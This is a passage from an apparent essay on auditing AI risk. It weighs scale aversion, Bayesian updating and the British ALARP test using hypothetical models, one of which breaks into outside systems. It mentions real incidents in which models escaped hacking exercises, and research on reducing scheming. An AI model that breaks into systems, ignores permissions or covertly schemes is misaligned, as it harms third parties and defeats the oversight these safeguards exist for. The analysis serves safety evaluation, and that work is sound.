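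These figures are weaker evidence for scale aversion than they appear. Many respondents felt that they were taking a test and resorted to a formula, such as squaring the number in the question, which automatically produces an exponent of 2. The questionnaire also didn't define "risk" or include any question comparing one large accident with many small ones. A nuclear engineer who distrusts very low probability estimates might give the same answers without believing that deaths in a large accident matter more.

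*The Cost of Risk Aversion* (Prevaes, 2023), a master's thesis at TU Delft, also suggests that attitudes to probability matter more than attitudes to size. Prevaes gave people a series of choices about flood risk and fitted their answers to standard models of decision-making. Respondents became less sensitive to further losses as losses grew, which is the opposite of scale aversion. But they overestimated small probabilities and treated all probabilities below 1 in 100 as much the same. Building these preferences into the Dutch flood standards made the optimal flooding probabilities roughly ten times lower, at a cost of €37 per resident a year, and the treatment of probability had the most influence on that result. An auditor who copied this attitude to probability would give a developer almost no credit for cutting a failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

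The economist Spackman suggested in *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007), a report for HSE, that the scale of an accident may matter more to people thinking as citizens than to people thinking about their own safety. Another team in the same project asked people to judge, as citizens, programmes that would prevent between 10 and 50 deaths. The factors that stood out were the victims' age, how long they suffered and who was to blame.

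None of this research concerned AI, and the Swedish study covered at most 1,000 deaths and Rheinberger's at most 100. The research therefore doesn't show how people would judge a far larger disaster, let alone extinction, where the loss is also permanent. It does undermine the claim that a steep limit line simply reflects what the public wants.

### How British regulators took the weight out of the numbers

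British Rail adopted an explicit weight in 1994, valuing the prevention of a death at £2 million where the risk affected many people who had little control over it, compared with £715,330 for accidents such as a fall from a platform. The higher figure came from expert judgements about six factors, including dread, blame and the potential for catastrophe. In 2003, after the surveys of 1998 and 2000, the Rail Safety and Standards Board dropped the distinction and used the government's value for road deaths in all cases. Jones-Lee and Spackman note that rail safety still gets higher priority in practice, for reasons outside the cost-benefit analysis.

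HSE made a similar change for chemical sites. It had used a risk integral with an exponent of about 1.4, but re-examined the evidence because of the plan to bring societal risk into planning decisions. *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009), a paper from inside HSE, summarises two reviews. The first, an internal memo of 2008, found little evidence that society is averse to multiple deaths as such. People reacted more strongly to some accidents because of dread, because someone was to blame, or because the event seemed to warn of further danger. The second, which the consultancy ERM wrote for HSE in 2009, found some qualitative support for scale aversion in decision-making as a whole, but opinion was on balance against including it in the numerical estimate.

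O'Donnell also lists practical objections to weighted integrals. They are hard to interpret, they become less accurate as uncertainty about the largest accidents grows, and an exponent above 1 can produce inconsistent decisions if someone divides a project into parts. The comparison lines that HSE was then considering for F-N curves did not explicitly include scale aversion.

Inspectors following HSE's now-withdrawn guidance on ALARP decisions likewise relied on the potential loss of life. An auditor can cite the guidance as evidence of why the regulator changed its approach, but not as a current rule.

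Although scale aversion was taken out of the estimate, inspectors could still consider public concern when they judged how much a company should spend on safety. The guidance distinguished this societal concern, which includes public outcry and loss of confidence in the regulator, from societal risk. An auditor can also keep the two separate by reporting the expected harm of Models A and B as equal and then explaining why B's failure might call for more precautions.

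### Overwhelmed services and lost trust

A large accident can do more damage than small ones that affect the same total number of victims, because it overwhelms the people who have to respond. Suppose Model B's yearly failure is a malicious package that infects 100 companies on one day and does 100 units of harm to each. If specialists can help only 20 companies at once, the other 80 have to wait, and each suffers another 50 units of harm. The event then does 14,000 units of harm instead of 10,000, and Model B is 1.4 times as bad as Model A.

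The correction depends on facts that the auditor can investigate, such as the number of specialists and the harm caused by delay. An auditor who also applied a severity weight to allow for overwhelmed services would count the delay twice. With the Dutch exponent of 2, raising the harm to 14,000 units would make Model B 19,600 times as bad as Model A instead of 10,000 times.

Indirect effects can also make a large accident less harmful than separate ones. Linnerooth-Bayer's *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (1993) mentions the economist Zeckhauser's argument that bereavement may be less when whole families die together. In software, a single repair may remove the cause of one large failure, whereas someone may have to find and correct each of 10,000 unrelated errors. Using an exponent above 1 means assuming that indirect effects always make large events worse.

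Lost trust is also a consequence, though it is harder to measure. If a break-in leads hospitals to abandon a useful and mostly safe model, the auditor can estimate how much patients lose. But if the model really is dangerous, abandoning it protects patients. Model A's 10,000 errors a year may also erode trust, perhaps less visibly, so the auditor has to look for this harm in both models.

### When a severe act reveals a disposition

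Slovic and colleagues thought formulas based on the death toll failed partly because accidents signal future trouble. This is probably the best reason to take Model B's failure more seriously than its direct harm suggests. A model that breaks into an outside system has shown that it will ignore a boundary when it has some reason to, and the same disposition may lead to more break-ins.

The auditor can represent this by revising the estimated frequency. Take the auditor who thought it 90% likely that Model B fails once a year and 10% likely that it fails 100 times. Suppose the model breaks into a system during its first 100,000 tasks, a hundredth of a year's work. The chance of at least one failure that early is about 1% at the lower rate and 63% at the higher one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the higher rate becomes

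0.1 × 0.632 / (0.1 × 0.632 + 0.9 × 0.00995) ≈ 0.88

The expected number of failures rises from 10.9 to about 88 a year, and the expected harm from 109,000 units to about 877,000. One false answer from Model A would barely change the auditor's estimates, because the auditor already expects 10,000 of them and knows their rate fairly well. The severe act therefore has a large effect on the verdict even without extra weight for severity.

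The disposition behind one kind of misbehaviour may also cause other kinds. In the invented model with five kinds of misbehaviour, a break-in might lead the auditor to think that the model disregards permissions generally. If the auditor then doubles the estimated frequency of data leaks and unauthorised deletions, the expected harm rises by another 4,000 units a year.

If the auditor multiplies the total by a severity weight because the act was "revealing", they count the disposition twice. The weight is also a poor measure of how revealing an act was. If a firewall stops the model's attempt at the same break-in, the attempt does no harm and so gets no weight, yet it is nearly as good evidence about what the model will do next. Conversely, a bad update can cause a very large loss while revealing nothing about the model's conduct.

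Severe acts may still tend to be better evidence than mild ones, since a break-in can take many deliberate steps and a false answer may be a simple mistake. But the strength of the evidence comes from those steps and the warnings the model ignored along the way. When system cards described milder forms of the recklessness behind the PyPI incident, an auditor looking for signals would have had reason to raise the estimated frequency of severe misconduct. An auditor who weighted acts by the harm they had done would have given those milder acts little weight.

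The auditor also lowers the estimated frequency if an investigation traces the break-in to a misconfigured test environment or retraining removes the behaviour. A severity weight depends only on the size of the harm, so it stays the same however much the auditor learns.

### Doubt about the estimate itself

Experts sometimes get their estimates badly wrong, and Hansson argues in *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000) that a rational decision-maker should allow for this. For people outside the field, the chance that the experts are mistaken may be a dominant part of the risk of a complex technology.

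This point matters most when someone claims that a failure is extremely rare. Model B would score the same as Model A under the Dutch exponent if it failed once in 10,000 years. Suppose a developer claims to have achieved that rate, but the auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the model still fails once a year. The expected frequency is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.01 a year, which is once a century. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance that the analysis is wrong, so the auditor's estimate would hardly change if the developer claimed a rate of once in a million years instead.

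This reasoning makes the expected harm of Model B about 100 times the developer's figure by raising the estimated frequency. A severity weight is the wrong correction for poor measurement, because it depends only on how large a harm is. It would penalise a severe failure even if the auditor knew its rate from years of records, and would add nothing for a minor failure whose rate was a guess. An auditor who distrusts the figures for Model B also has a reason to avoid steep exponents, which magnify any error in those figures.

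Some people dislike uncertain probabilities even when the expected harm is the same. Linnerooth-Bayer discusses an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser in which doctors choose between two equally effective drugs. One causes cancer in 1 patient in 1,000. The other has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of causing cancer in 1 patient in 100. The expected number of cases is the same for both drugs, at one per 1,000 patients. The second drug is a much better candidate for further testing, since a test could show that it is safe or that doctors should stop using it. Similarly, uncertainty about Model B's failure rate may justify more testing before release. This reason for caution weakens once tests have narrowed the uncertainty, whereas a weight based on the size of the harm would not change.

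### Avoiding catastrophe against sharing risk equally

An auditor could accept all these corrections and still hold scale aversion as a value in itself, which no measurement can refute. Critics argue that scale aversion conflicts with other things people value.

The decision analyst Keeney showed in 1980 that giving large harms extra weight conflicts with sharing risk equally. The table compares three ways of exposing 1,000 people to a danger that kills one of them on average, and is adapted from Linnerooth-Bayer's account of the argument. The last column gives the average of the squared number of deaths, as in a risk integral with an exponent of 2.

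| Who bears the risk | Expected deaths | Chance of three or more deaths | Average of deaths squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of dying | 1 | 8% | 2 |
| Two people each have a 1 in 2 chance and the rest have none | 1 | 0% | 1.5 |
| There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies together | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Most people would think it fairer to give everyone a small separate risk than to make two people each toss a coin for their lives. But spreading the risk makes it possible for many people to die, if only by coincidence, while concentrating it limits the deaths to two. The coin tosses therefore get a better squared score, and choosing one person and killing them for certain gets a still better score of 1.

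The same conflict can arise with Model B. If 1,000 customers each give it 10,000 tasks a year, each customer has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe failure. Suppose the developer could arrange the work so that only two customers were exposed, each with a 1 in 2 chance. An auditor who squared the number of customers harmed would have to prefer that arrangement, although the two customers would have good reason to object.

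Linnerooth-Bayer replies that Keeney's result depends on expected utility theory, in which only outcomes have value and how the probabilities arise doesn't matter. People may object to a shared lottery they can't control, regardless of how many die, which Linnerooth-Bayer calls collective-fatality risk aversion. Someone with this aversion can consistently prefer separate risks to the coin tosses, because separate risks are fairer, and also to the danger that everyone dies together, because each person faces a separate chance.

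The reply removes the inconsistency, but it also changes the reason for the extra weight. The objection is now to how people are exposed to the danger, and that objection can apply to small harms too. Hansson similarly argues that because people impose risks on one another, consent and responsibility matter as well as probabilities and outcomes. A user who asks Model A a question has at least chosen to rely on it, while a company that Model B breaks into may never have dealt with the developer. That is a good reason to treat the break-in more strictly, but it is equally good whether the break-in does 10 units of harm or 10,000, so an auditor who multiplies by size to reflect lack of consent will get both cases wrong.

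### Theories that weight probabilities

Some theories of rational choice allow a person to care about the spread of outcomes without treating each further unit of harm as worse than the last. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed one in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). To value a gamble, a person starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) equals p, the result is expected utility. If r(p) equals p², improvements that may not happen count for less, and the worst outcomes count for more.

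With r(p) = p² and harm measured in units, a model's score is the average harm in the worse of two independent years. Model A scores about 10,056 units, which is close to its expected harm because its harm varies little from year to year. Model B scores about 15,200, or 1.5 times as much as Model A. With this r, the score can never exceed twice the expected harm, however severe the failure. If both models carried out 10 billion tasks a year, Model B would score less than 2% worse than Model A.

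Buchak's theory therefore gives a reasonable defence of some extra caution about Model B, but not of the Dutch exponent. It also allows rational people to choose different functions for r, including r(p) = p, so it permits extra weight without requiring it. An auditor judging risks to other people needs a further reason to impose one attitude to risk on all of them.

Momal's version of Farmer's approach also weights probabilities, but without an upper limit. It multiplies the size of a loss by its probability raised to a power below 1. With the power that matches Farmer's line, a loss with a probability of 1 in a million counts for 100 times its expected value, and a loss with a probability of 1 in a billion counts for 1,000 times. Momal admits that this may seem odd, since the multiplier grows as the accident becomes less likely. If the developer of a model like B cut its failure rate to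 a tenth, the model's score would fall by a factor of less than five.

### Ranking the principles instead of weighting them

Rescher's three rules, which Schaerlaekens uses to defend the Flemish maximum, do not require an exponent. An auditor would first ask whether Model B's failure is a realistic possibility, and at once a year it plainly is. The auditor would then ask whether 10,000 units of harm in one event is a catastrophe. If so, the auditor rejects Model B however many small errors Model A makes. If not, only the last rule applies, which compares expected harm, and the two models tie.

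This ordering matches how many people talk about disasters, but it makes the verdict depend on where the auditor sets the boundary. If catastrophe begins at 10,000 units, a model that causes 9,999 units of harm once a year gets no extra weight, but one more unit per event would rule it out. Schaerlaekens accepts that the boundary varies with circumstances. Most people would call the loss of 50 lives a catastrophe, but a general in the First World War might have considered it trivial. An auditor who calls Model B's failure catastrophic should therefore also say what customers would use instead and how often that would fail.

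### What extra weight costs in small harms

Small accidents and private risks cause far more deaths than disasters. Linnerooth-Bayer cites American figures in which heart disease, smoking and obesity cause at least a hundred times as many deaths as hurricanes, air crashes and nuclear accidents. Money that a government spends on preventing disasters could often save more lives elsewhere, and some researchers consider it a moral duty to save as many as possible.

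Giving large harms extra weight can favor an improvement that prevents less harm in total. Suppose a company uses both Model A and Model B and can make only one improvement. It can eliminate all of Model A's errors, which would prevent 10,000 units of harm a year, or it can make Model B's failures slightly rarer. With an exponent of 1.4, the two options count as equally good if the second cuts the failure rate by 2.5%, which would prevent an average of 250 units a year. With the Dutch exponent of 2, a cut of 0.01% is enough, which would prevent an average of one unit a year.

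Linnerooth-Bayer defends people's right to make such a trade. Nearly all spending leads to some loss of life, and societies routinely give up life expectancy for other benefits without being called irrational. Cost-benefit analysis favours neutrality only on the assumption that people care only about their own chances of survival and that nobody else would pay to protect them.

That defence depends on the affected people wanting large harms to carry extra weight, and the surveys of rail passengers provide little evidence that they do. An auditor who still proposes an exponent of 1.4 could ask users, in the form the Underground researchers used, whether they would accept 10,000 units of harm from small errors to prevent 250 units from a break-in.

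## Applying the ALARP test to an audit finding

An auditor who counts every unit of harm equally can still insist on stronger precautions against break-ins than against wrong answers. British regulators do something similar with the ALARP test, which requires a company to reduce each risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An auditor applying this test judges what the developer has done about Model B's failure, without having to decide how many small errors that failure equals.

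### The mining case behind the test

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground road when part of its side fell and killed him. According to an account of *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the side was hard clay without timber supports, with a slippery layer that did not bind to the material next to it. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. According to the legal charity CASCAIDr (2017), an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that preventing the failure had not been "reasonably practicable".

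In the 1949 Court of Appeal case *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith explained that a mine owner must weigh a risk against the money, time or trouble of averting it. The owner has a defence only if the two are grossly disproportionate, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". If an auditor adopted this rule, the developer would have to prove that the money, time or trouble a safety measure required was grossly disproportionate to the risk, and the auditor would not have to prove that the measure was worthwhile.

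The gross disproportion rule has weaker legal support than its long use suggests. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in a British safety magazine, points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim and predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which HSE enforces. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), a UK Supreme Court case about older factory law, Lord Mance's leading judgment called the test an "unjustified gloss" on the wording of the statute, SHP reports. HSE has nevertheless kept the test. It is reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of the framework around them (HSE, 2025). No statute obliges an AI auditor to use gross disproportion, so an auditor who uses it has to defend it as a policy.

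### The three regions

HSE applies the test only to risks of middling size. It first set out the framework for nuclear power stations, in a document now on the website of ONR, after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor recommended guidelines on tolerable risk. In 2001 HSE extended it to other hazards, with these boundaries for one person's yearly risk of death:

| Region | Yearly risk of death | What the company must do |
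|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between the upper limit and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Follow good practice and take any further step that is reasonably practicable |

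HSE describes the figures as guidelines and allows an activity to stay in the top region for exceptional reasons. Few industries come near the upper limits. In 1999/2000, the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming and forestry and 1 in 21,000 in construction. HSE can also act when the average risk is very low. Domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, but HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped safety checks.

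The regions combine rules that HSE considered inadequate on their own. Comparing costs and benefits alone sets no upper limit on risk, so the top region adds one. Requiring everyone to use the best available technology, regardless of cost, would mean furniture factories had to be as clean as factories that produce medicines.

An auditor can't apply these figures directly to an AI model whose failures rarely kill. A customer who runs 1,000 tasks a year on Model B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe event. That equals the limit for the public, but the limit is for deaths and the event here is a break-in, so the auditor has to set new boundaries. Under the provisional limit of one event of 10,000 units every ten years, Model B would be in the unacceptable region, and the developer could not defend the risk by citing the cost of reducing it. The cost comparisons below assume a more lenient boundary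 that puts Model B in the middle region.

### Good practice before arithmetic

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says that in the great majority of cases, inspectors can decide whether a risk is ALARP by comparing a company's precautions with established good practice. *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (HSE, 2003) defines good practice as the standards HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. These may come from official codes, standards bodies or trade associations, or may be unwritten if an industry has a well-defined practice. Good practice is a minimum, and HSE distinguishes it from "best practice", which usually goes beyond what the law requires.

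For hazards that could harm many people at once, good practice may not be enough. The company then reviews its accident scenarios, applies relevant good practice, and looks for further measures. In these cases, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments about the probability of failure. An auditor who followed this approach would not accept a rate of 1 in 10 million tasks as a reason to let agents run with their permission checks off.

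In its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, HSE reduced the rest of the test to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator answers the first by listing possible measures before discussing whether they are worth the money. For Model B, the list might include a filter on uploads to public software repositories, a monitor that watches the model's actions, human approval for anything outside the customer's own systems, and a smaller release. The developer then has to adopt each measure or give a reason for rejecting it.

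*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE note for inspectors of hazardous installations, limits the reasons a company can give for not adopting a safety measure. The company must adopt every measure or combination of measures that is reasonably practicable, and can't choose a less protective option because it is much cheaper. It must also count any risk that a measure moves to other people. For example, storing a chemical in drums instead of a large tank protects the neighbours but endangers the workers who handle the drums.

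### How far cost may exceed benefit

If the answer still isn't obvious, the company compares costs and benefits in money. It must adopt a measure unless the cost exceeds the value of the harm prevented multiplied by a proportion factor. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis uses a factor of 1. HSE's note sets the factor at 1 or possibly 2 for risks that are almost broadly acceptable, and at 10 or more for risks on the edge of the unacceptable region. Between these levels, the factor is a matter of professional judgement. According to HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE proposed a factor of up to 3 for workers, 2 for members of the public at low risk and 10 for those at high risk at the Sizewell B inquiry.

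HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. The second judgement assumes that the explosion is reasonably likely. Suppose preventing a death is worth £1 million, the approximate value in HSE's note. Removing a 1 in 1,500 chance of the explosion is then worth £100,000, so the ratio of cost to benefit is 10 and the measure only just qualifies at the highest usual factor. If the chance were 1 in 15,000, the ratio would be 100, so the company needs an estimate of the probability even when 150 lives are at stake.

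### Where British practice puts its caution

HSE now judges ALARP using the potential loss of life, which counts the deaths a measure would prevent without giving them extra weight. It applies much of its caution when deciding how much a company must spend to prevent those deaths. Its legal guidance, which HSE quotes in instructions on safety reports, states that judgements of gross disproportion should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". HSE's *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions*, an earlier version of the inspectors' note, said this possibility was likely to be a major consideration.

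An auditor who applied a factor of 2 to Model A and 10 to Model B would give large harms extra weight when deciding what the developer must spend. At £100 a unit, the developer would have to spend up to £200 to prevent a unit of harm from A's errors and up to £1,000 to prevent one from B's failures. This fivefold weighting is modest compared with the 40 that a risk integral implies or the 10,000 of the Dutch exponent, and it doesn't keep growing with the size of the event.

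The auditor still needs a reason for the higher factor. If the reason is only that many people would suffer at once, it is scale aversion again, and there is little evidence that people want that. HSE's other reasons are better. A risk close to the upper limit may actually be above it, because estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Spending generously there also protects a company against its own mistakes. This argument would apply equally to a frequent small harm close to its limit.

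A high factor can waste money if the budget is fixed. A developer that spends £5 million a year at a ratio of 10 prevents 5,000 units of harm, whereas the same money would prevent 50,000 units at a ratio of 1. In principle the developer must also adopt every measure with a ratio of 1, which would remove the conflict, but staff and time are limited. An auditor should therefore check that the developer has taken the measures that cost least per unit of harm prevented before demanding more expensive ones.

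HSE's documents also differ on whether societal risk alone is enough to require a measure. The inspectors' note requires a measure if either individual or societal risk makes it reasonably practicable. The withdrawn guidance for chemical sites reported a policy of not enforcing measures that reduce only societal risk, and asked operators to take cheap ones voluntarily. Model B poses little risk to any one person, so an auditor who followed the more lenient policy could recommend most of the precautions against its failures but not require them.

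### Whether Model B needs a monitor

Model B causes 10,000 units of expected harm a year, which is £1 million at £100 a unit. Suppose a monitor would halve the harm, a benefit of £500,000 a year, and would cost £2 million a year to run. The cost is four times the benefit, so the developer may do without the monitor if the proportion factor is 2 but must install it if the factor is 10.

HSE expects a company to vary the assumptions in such a calculation, particularly when using it to argue against a measure. The table shows the calculation for the monitor under different assumptions.

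| Assumption | Yearly cost | Yearly harm prevented | Ratio | Required at a factor of 2? | Required at a factor of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | £2 million | £500,000 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Model B fails 10.9 times a year | £2 million | £5.45 million | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Model B fails once in ten years | £2 million | £50,000 | 40 | No | No |
| The developer saves £300,000 on dealing with incidents | £1.7 million | £500,000 | 3.4 | No | Yes |
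| Staff who review the alarms leak data worth £50,000 | £2 million | £450,000 | 4.4 | No | Yes |
| The developer adds £10 million for a delayed release | £12 million | £500,000 | 24 | No | No |

The auditor who gave Model B a 10% chance of failing a hundred times a year expects 10.9 failures a year. At that rate the monitor is worth more than it costs, so the developer must install it whatever the factor. The choice between a factor of 2 and a factor of 10 matters only if Model B fails between about 0.4 and 2 times a year. Since 10,000 clean test runs can't rule out thousands of failures a year, better evidence about the failure rate may settle whether the monitor is required sooner than a debate about the factor would.

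The period over which the developer spreads the cost can matter as much. Suppose the £2 million were a single payment to build the monitor. If the developer replaces Model B after six months and charges the whole cost to it, the monitor prevents £250,000 of harm and the ratio is 8. If the same monitor works equally well on the developer's later models for four years, it prevents £2 million of harm and the ratio is 1. Discounting makes little difference over four years, since HSE discounts later costs at 3.5% a year and safety benefits at an effective 1.5%. An auditor should ask whether a safeguard will outlast the model before accepting that it costs too much.

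When a developer could install several measures, the result can depend on whether the auditor assesses them together or one after another. A filter that costs £200,000 a year and prevents 30% of the harm has a ratio of 0.7, so the developer must install it. If the monitor then halves the remaining harm, it prevents only £350,000, and its ratio rises to 5.7. But HSE compares every option and combination with the same starting point. Together the filter and the monitor cost £2.2 million and prevent £650,000 of harm, a ratio of 3.4. With a factor of 5, the developer would have to install both under HSE's method, but could refuse the monitor if the auditor assessed it as an addition to the filter. The combined ratio is low partly because the filter is cheap, so the auditor should report both calculations.

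### Good practice and costs in a young industry

Following established good practice resolves most British ALARP cases, but AI developers have few settled standards to follow. For new technology, HSE advises applying whatever good practice exists and then working from first principles. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* describes its ALARP documents as meant for activities that have no established good practice or could cause a disaster. But HSE rules out cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument for an ALARP decision, and an AI auditor without agreed standards may have little else to use.

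Some practices are obvious enough to require without a calculation. The four Claude incidents occurred in exercises that should have run offline, so an auditor could reasonably require, as a minimum, a check that a hacking exercise is isolated. Deciding when one company's stricter safeguard becomes a standard for the others is harder. HSE warns inspectors not to enforce a high standard merely because a few employers have adopted it, and lets a company drop a voluntary standard that exceeds good practice. But in an industry with only a few leading developers, a standard adopted by a few companies may already cover most of the industry. An auditor would need an independent body to decide which of those companies' practices the rest should follow.

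Developers also know far more than auditors about what a safeguard costs, and they have a reason to exaggerate the cost. HSE's inspectors face the same problem with chemical companies. They accept only the cost of a solution that is fit for purpose, deduct whatever the company saves by adopting it, and decide as a team whether the cost is disproportionate. HSE also commissioned databases of risk-reduction measures and their costs, so inspectors had figures to compare with the company's. AI auditors could build a similar record from the safeguards developers already run.

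The cost of delay is the hardest to check. Asquith counted time as part of the sacrifice, so a developer can fairly include it. But in the table, £10 million for a late release makes the monitor's cost grossly disproportionate even at a factor of 10. If customers buy a rival's model in the meantime, much of that sum is a transfer between companies rather than a loss to society. An auditor should ask for the ratio with and without the cost of delay, and consider whether the developer could release the model to fewer customers while it builds the monitor.

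### A vague factor and a missing ceiling

HSE has no formula for deciding when a disproportion is gross, and says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account. The answer can also change with public opinion. The earlier version of the inspectors' note warned that after an accident, measures that had seemed grossly disproportionate, such as burying gas tanks under mounds of earth, might no longer seem so. An auditor with this much freedom could choose the disproportion factor that gives the verdict they prefer on Model B's monitor.

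The auditor can limit this freedom by publishing the factor before seeing the developer's costs, and by reporting the ratio so that readers can apply a different factor. Two auditors who use factors of 1 and 10 disagree at most tenfold about how much a developer should spend on preventing a unit of harm, whereas with aversion exponents of 1 and 2 they could disagree ten-thousandfold about how bad Model B is.

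A more serious danger is that a model could pass the test because nobody knows how to make it safer. Under HSE's note, a risk is ALARP if neither the inspectors nor the operator can identify another reasonable measure. That is usually a sign of thorough work at a chemical plant, where engineers have decades of experience to draw on, but for an AI model it may only mean that researchers have not yet found a remedy. Model B could then pass while causing a severe event every year, and so could a model that failed a hundred times a year.

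HSE avoids this result by setting an upper limit that applies whatever the benefits. An auditor who uses the cost comparison without the limit applies only part of the British system. If the limit were one severe event every ten years, Model B's rate would be five times too high even with the monitor, and the developer would have to find a more effective measure or keep the model off the market. Since no legislature has set such a limit for AI, the auditor must propose one and say who agreed to it. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly for highly uncertain hazards and for harms that nobody can price, which is another reason to keep a limit that doesn't depend on it.

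### ALARP in AI safety cases

Researchers have begun to propose the ALARP test for AI, mostly as part of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises existing safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, for concentrating on tests before release. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and the paper recommends that AI developers document their decisions in the same way.

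Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that knows about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A developer can't remove all such knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before answering. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it, and Feakins and colleagues recommend ALARP for this decision. They also cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that nobody approved, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. Even after a reduction that large, a developer applying ALARP could stop only if it showed that reducing the rate further would cost grossly more than it was worth.

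Feakins and colleagues go too far when they suggest that ALARP also eases the problem of existential catastrophe, whose severity may seem infinite. If the harm were infinite, any measure that made it even slightly less likely would have an infinite benefit, and no cost could be disproportionate. The test gives an answer only after someone has put a finite value on the catastrophe or replaced the comparison of cost and benefit with a limit on the catastrophe's probability.

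Other recent proposals leave out parts of the British test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates for arguing that a developer's risk is within tolerable bounds, or that the developer has complied with a recognised safety framework. A developer could complete either argument without listing the precautions it had rejected. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the principle to machine-learning and other complex models in safety-critical engineering, where the expected harm from wrong or misused outputs must be weighed against the benefits. It defines ALARP as reducing risk until further reduction becomes "disproportionate", rather than "grossly disproportionate". Taken literally, this definition implies a disproportion factor of about 1, which would allow the developer of Model B to refuse the monitor.

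Standards bodies have taken a similar approach but have not settled the factor. Ziosi and colleagues note that the international standard IEC 31010 lists ALARP among its methods for setting risk criteria. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) describe two standards that call for a safety argument, UL 4600 for autonomous products and DNV's recommended practice for systems that use AI. They also adopt a view that Koopman and Widen developed for autonomous systems, in which safety means satisfying a set of constraints instead of minimising risk. One constraint is to reduce risk sufficiently, and others can cover legal and ethical duties. On this view, a developer could not use a favourable cost calculation to excuse breaching another constraint, such as a ban on entering other people's systems.

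### Conditions in place of a score

An ALARP verdict determines what the developer must do before and after release. Suppose an auditor has placed Model B in the middle region and chosen a factor of 5. Together, the filter and the monitor cost 3.4 times the harm they would prevent, so the developer must adopt them. Human approval for every action outside the customer's systems would prevent £900,000 of harm a year but cost £12 million, a ratio of 13, so the developer may leave it out. The auditor would approve the release on condition that the filter and the monitor are working first, and would record why the developer rejected human approval and who accepted the remaining risk.

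If a fact-checking step would halve Model A's errors for £3 million a year, the ratio would be 6. That exceeds the factor of 2, so the developer could release the model without the step. The two models do the same expected harm, and the auditor has counted that harm equally, but only Model B needs expensive safeguards. The difference comes partly from the cost of the measures and partly from the factor, so a developer who objects to the verdict can see which to challenge.

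The conditions also have to change as knowledge does. HSE expects companies to keep looking for new measures and allows them to relax existing ones only exceptionally, such as when a substance proves far less toxic than people had thought. If automated reviewers cut the cost of approving Model B's actions from £12 million to £4 million, the ratio would fall to 4.4 and the developer would have to reconsider a measure it had rightly rejected. HSE accepts that an old plant may not need to meet every standard for a new one, because rebuilding it can cost too much. A developer could make the same argument for a model already in use, but its next model would have to meet current good practice from the start.

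## Treating harms that cannot be undone

Under ALARP, Model B's developer may have to add human approval later if it becomes cheaper. But this will not help a company whose confidential data the model has already leaked. When nobody can repair a harm, the auditor has to consider when to allow a release as well as which precautions to require.

### What "irreversible" can mean

Some harms cannot be repaired, as when a person dies or an attacker reads a password. Others could be repaired, but at a cost no one would pay, as when a hospital would have to re-enter twenty years of records from paper files. An event can also rule out later choices, even if it has not yet done any damage. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can never fully withdraw the model.

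In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) places impossible and costly repair on a single scale, ranked by the cost of restoration. Permanence in this sense makes a harm more serious but does not by itself justify special precautions. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is permanent but does not call for regulation. Every loss is irreversible in the literal sense, since even an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working cannot be recovered.

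Death is irreversible, so every accident on a regulator's F-N curve does permanent harm, whether it kills one person or 200. Irreversibility is therefore no reason to draw a limit line with a slope steeper than -1. An auditor can account for permanence by counting the harm over its whole duration, without adding a severity weight.

Sunstein's two conceptions of irreversibility involve more than how serious a harm is. One, from economics, concerns the value of keeping choices open, and the other, from environmental ethics, concerns unique losses, such as the extinction of a species. People who mourn a species don't regard it as interchangeable with money, even if they would accept some limit on spending to save it. This second conception doesn't recommend any particular precaution, but it gives an auditor a reason to describe a unique loss, such as a family's only photographs, in its own terms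 instead of only adding units to a total.

### How waiting can be worth more than releasing

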